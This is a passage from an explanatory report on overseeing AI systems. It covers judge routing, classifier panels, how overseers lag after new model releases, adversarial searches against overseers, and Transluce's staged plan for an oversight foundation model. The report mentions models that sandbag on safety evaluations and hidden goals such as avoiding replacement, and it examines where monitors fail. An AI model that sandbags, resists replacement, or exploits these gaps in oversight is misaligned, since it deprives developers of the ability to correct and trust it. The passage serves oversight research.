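Even perfect routing helps only if the specialists are good enough. If a router had sent each test in the study by Huang and colleagues to the fine-tuned judge that scored best on it, the judges would have beaten GPT-4 only on the Prometheus test, for which GPT-4 had written the reference marks. The obvious rule of sending each test to the judge built for it would not always have picked the best judge, because Auto-J outscored PandaLM on PandaLM's own test set. Those judges were small and are now old. Kong and colleagues' proof verifier, which beat GPT-5.5, would be a better candidate to route proofs to.

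A developer can avoid routing mistakes by running every specialist on every case and acting on any alarm. This multiplies the computation and increases the number of false alarms. If each of ten classifiers wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, together they flag 4.9%. They still miss any problem that lies outside all ten domains.

Combining overseers can also improve accuracy within one domain, though the measured gains have been modest. In the experiments described earlier, adding a small general model to rule-based checking of mathematics raised the trained model's best average score by 2.3 points. Three of the eight cascades in the table above outscored both of their components, though they beat GPT-4 by less than a point.

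A panel of overseers helps more when its members make different mistakes. The three judges that Huang and colleagues trained on the same data would mostly give the same verdicts, despite their different designs. Developers should therefore vary the training data, since changing only the architecture is unlikely to be enough.

### Retraining as supervised systems change

Retraining a judge on newer models' answers is the most direct way to limit the loss when it judges new models. On newer models' answers, judges trained on older models' answers scored about 4 points lower than judges trained on newer ones. Singh and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which base models or training methods lost most when judging newer answers, so they recommend testing each judge separately.

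A developer has to collect answers from the new model, label them, train the overseer and test it before putting it into use. Until then, the overseer is out of date. If a new version of the supervised system appears every T weeks and retraining takes D weeks, with D less than T, the overseer is out of date for this share of the time:

D / T

If a new version is released every 12 weeks and retraining the overseer takes three weeks, the overseer is out of date a quarter of the time. A 4-point loss during those weeks lowers its average accuracy over the year by only about 1 point, but the loss comes just after each release, when developers know least about how the new version behaves. If retraining takes longer than the time between releases, the overseer is always out of date.

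The developer of the supervised system can shorten the delay by collecting answers from a pre-release version, but an outside auditor can do this only with early access. Labelling is often the slowest step. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, every question had a known answer, so a program could label the responses. Experts take much longer to judge proofs, and an operator may wait months for enough real examples of a rare hazard.

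Retraining an overseer only when its accuracy falls would save money, but detecting the fall also requires labels. Suppose an overseer was 70% accurate on the previous version of the system it checks. At the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 1,000 labelled answers from the new version for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop. Once the operator has those labels, it may make sense to retrain anyway and keep some of them for testing.

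Some overseers can get fresh labels automatically. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* learned to predict what the supervised system would do, so the researchers could check its predictions by sampling the system's answers. But the observer and the supervised system shared weights, so training one also changed the other. To limit this, the researchers regularly trained the supervised system back towards its original answers.

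The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on transcripts from the original system and 0.899 on transcripts from the altered one. The researchers suggest that this small drop may have occurred because the training data described the old system. They propose drawing new samples from the current system throughout training, but didn't test this.

The altered system was also easier for other overseers to check. Asking it about its own conduct gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776 before it was altered. The researchers could not tell whether its behaviour had become more obvious, its internal states easier to read or its self-reports more accurate. A developer who retrains an overseer of this kind therefore also has to retest the supervised system.

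Retraining is less effective when the supervised system, or someone using it, searches for inputs that the overseer gets wrong. New data can correct the mistakes already found, but the next search may find others. The Go program lost to newly trained opponents after each attempt to repair it.

### Training on many oversight tasks

The most ambitious remedy is to train an overseer on so many tasks that few new ones are unfamiliar. In mid-2026, Transluce published a plan for a foundation model for oversight, with three phases of training:

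1. The model learns to predict the results of a large and varied collection of experiments on one supervised system.
2. Reinforcement learning teaches it to reason through harder tasks whose answers a program can check.
3. Further training teaches it to answer questions in ordinary language, by writing a suitable experiment and proposing inputs for it.

Each experiment is a Python program that can change the supervised system's input, activations or weights, measure the effects and record selected values. For example, the sandbagging program described earlier tests whether the system does worse on a given kind of task when the tasks are labelled as safety evaluations.

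The program starts with the kind of task but records it last, after recording whether the labelled answers scored more than 1.5 points lower. A model that learns to predict each recorded value from the earlier ones therefore has to predict what kind of task caused a drop of more than 1.5 points, which is the question an auditor would ask.

This is a form of Bayesian inference:

P(kind of task | marks fell) ∝ P(marks fell | kind of task) × P(kind of task)

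The last factor is how common each kind of task was among the inputs the developers ran the program on. Suppose the system sandbags on the tasks in 1% of 10,000 inputs, and the program detects this half the time. On the other 9,900, random variation in the marks produces a fall large enough to be recorded as sandbagging in 0.5% of cases. The records then contain about 50 real cases and 50 accidental ones. If the sandbagging tasks made up only 0.1% of the inputs, about 5 of the 55 recorded cases would be real, and the model would learn to give mostly misleading answers.

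Transluce recognises this problem, and warns that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

Transluce estimates that it could obtain about 100,000 programs by extracting ten experiments from each of 10,000 machine learning papers. A language model would turn each experiment's description into code. The code need not reproduce the original experiment faithfully, since the training data come from running the new program. Transluce is less sure how to produce 10,000 varied inputs for each program. It might generate them with a language model or adapt real text, but it still has to test this.

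The computation could be expensive. One run of the sandbagging program, with 20 tasks done twice each, requires 40 answers from the supervised system and 40 marks from the judge. If a typical program needed as many model calls, a billion runs would take 80 billion calls, or $8 million at a hundredth of a cent each. The planned experiments also concern only one supervised system. A new version could require repeating many of them, so broader training does not remove the delay in retraining.

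Transluce's oversight-as-inference hypothesis is that such programs can express every well-defined oversight question. So far it rests on worked examples, which also show how a program can run correctly and still compute the answer to the wrong question.

One program looks for hidden objectives by asking a judge whether the system's replies work towards a goal, such as avoiding replacement, and whether the system denies having that goal. For example, the system might advise engineers to delay a risky migration that would also replace it. A judge could decide that this advice serves the goal, and the system could truthfully deny having it. The program would then report a hidden objective, although the system had only given sound advice.

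Under the plan, human evaluators would address part of this problem. The finished assistant would show its program and explain why the program fits the question, and evaluators who took no part in the training would rate both. Transluce hopes they will find both accurate on a majority of questions, which is a low standard for an audit that nobody else checks.

Transluce plans to test the approach in stages because training at full scale would be very risky. In the table, a record is the result of running one program on one input.

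| Stage | Approximate scale | Result Transluce hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate tasks | 10,000 records; 1–8 billion parameters | Success rises on easy tasks, and the propensity bound starts to improve on hard ones |
| 2. About 100 tasks together | 100,000 records; 8–30 billion parameters | After more training on one task, the model beats the stage 1 model for that task |
| 3a. No task-specific training | 1 million records; 30 billion parameters | The model finds unwanted behaviour more often than several baselines |
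| 3b. The same at larger scale | 10 million records; 100 billion parameters | The model beats the specialised models from stage 1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on searches for behaviour | Not specified | The model approaches evolutionary search with equal computation |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on varied tasks | Not specified | Broad training beats separate training on each kind of task |

Stage 2 is the first test of whether practice on some tasks helps with others. However, the stage 2 model may be several times larger than the stage 1 model, and could perform better for that reason alone. A convincing test would compare models of equal size. Stage 3 comes closer to testing what matters outside the training domain, particularly if Transluce leaves whole kinds of task out of the training data. None of the stages tests whether an overseer trained on one supervised system can oversee another.

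Later results are encouraging but inconclusive. In September 2026, Steinhardt announced initial results, including scaling laws for finding inputs that elicit a given behaviour, as well as the assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The announcement gave no performance figures, so it doesn't show whether the tasks helped one another.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested mixed training with two kinds of question, one about what the supervised system would do and one about a hidden instruction behind an answer the system had given. An observer trained on an equal mix had an average AUROC of 0.904 on tests outside the training tasks, compared with 0.878 and 0.890 for each kind alone. The improvement is modest, and the mix included only two kinds of question, far fewer than the 100 tasks in Transluce's second stage.

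The same project also gives some support to the plan's reinforcement learning phase. Rewarding the observer for checkable predictions raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering, though it still scored higher without reasoning.

Anthropic reports that activation oracles generalise far beyond their training data, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public versions often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. Broader training can widen an overseer's domain without teaching it to recognise the limits of that domain, so even a foundation model for oversight would need some way to abstain.
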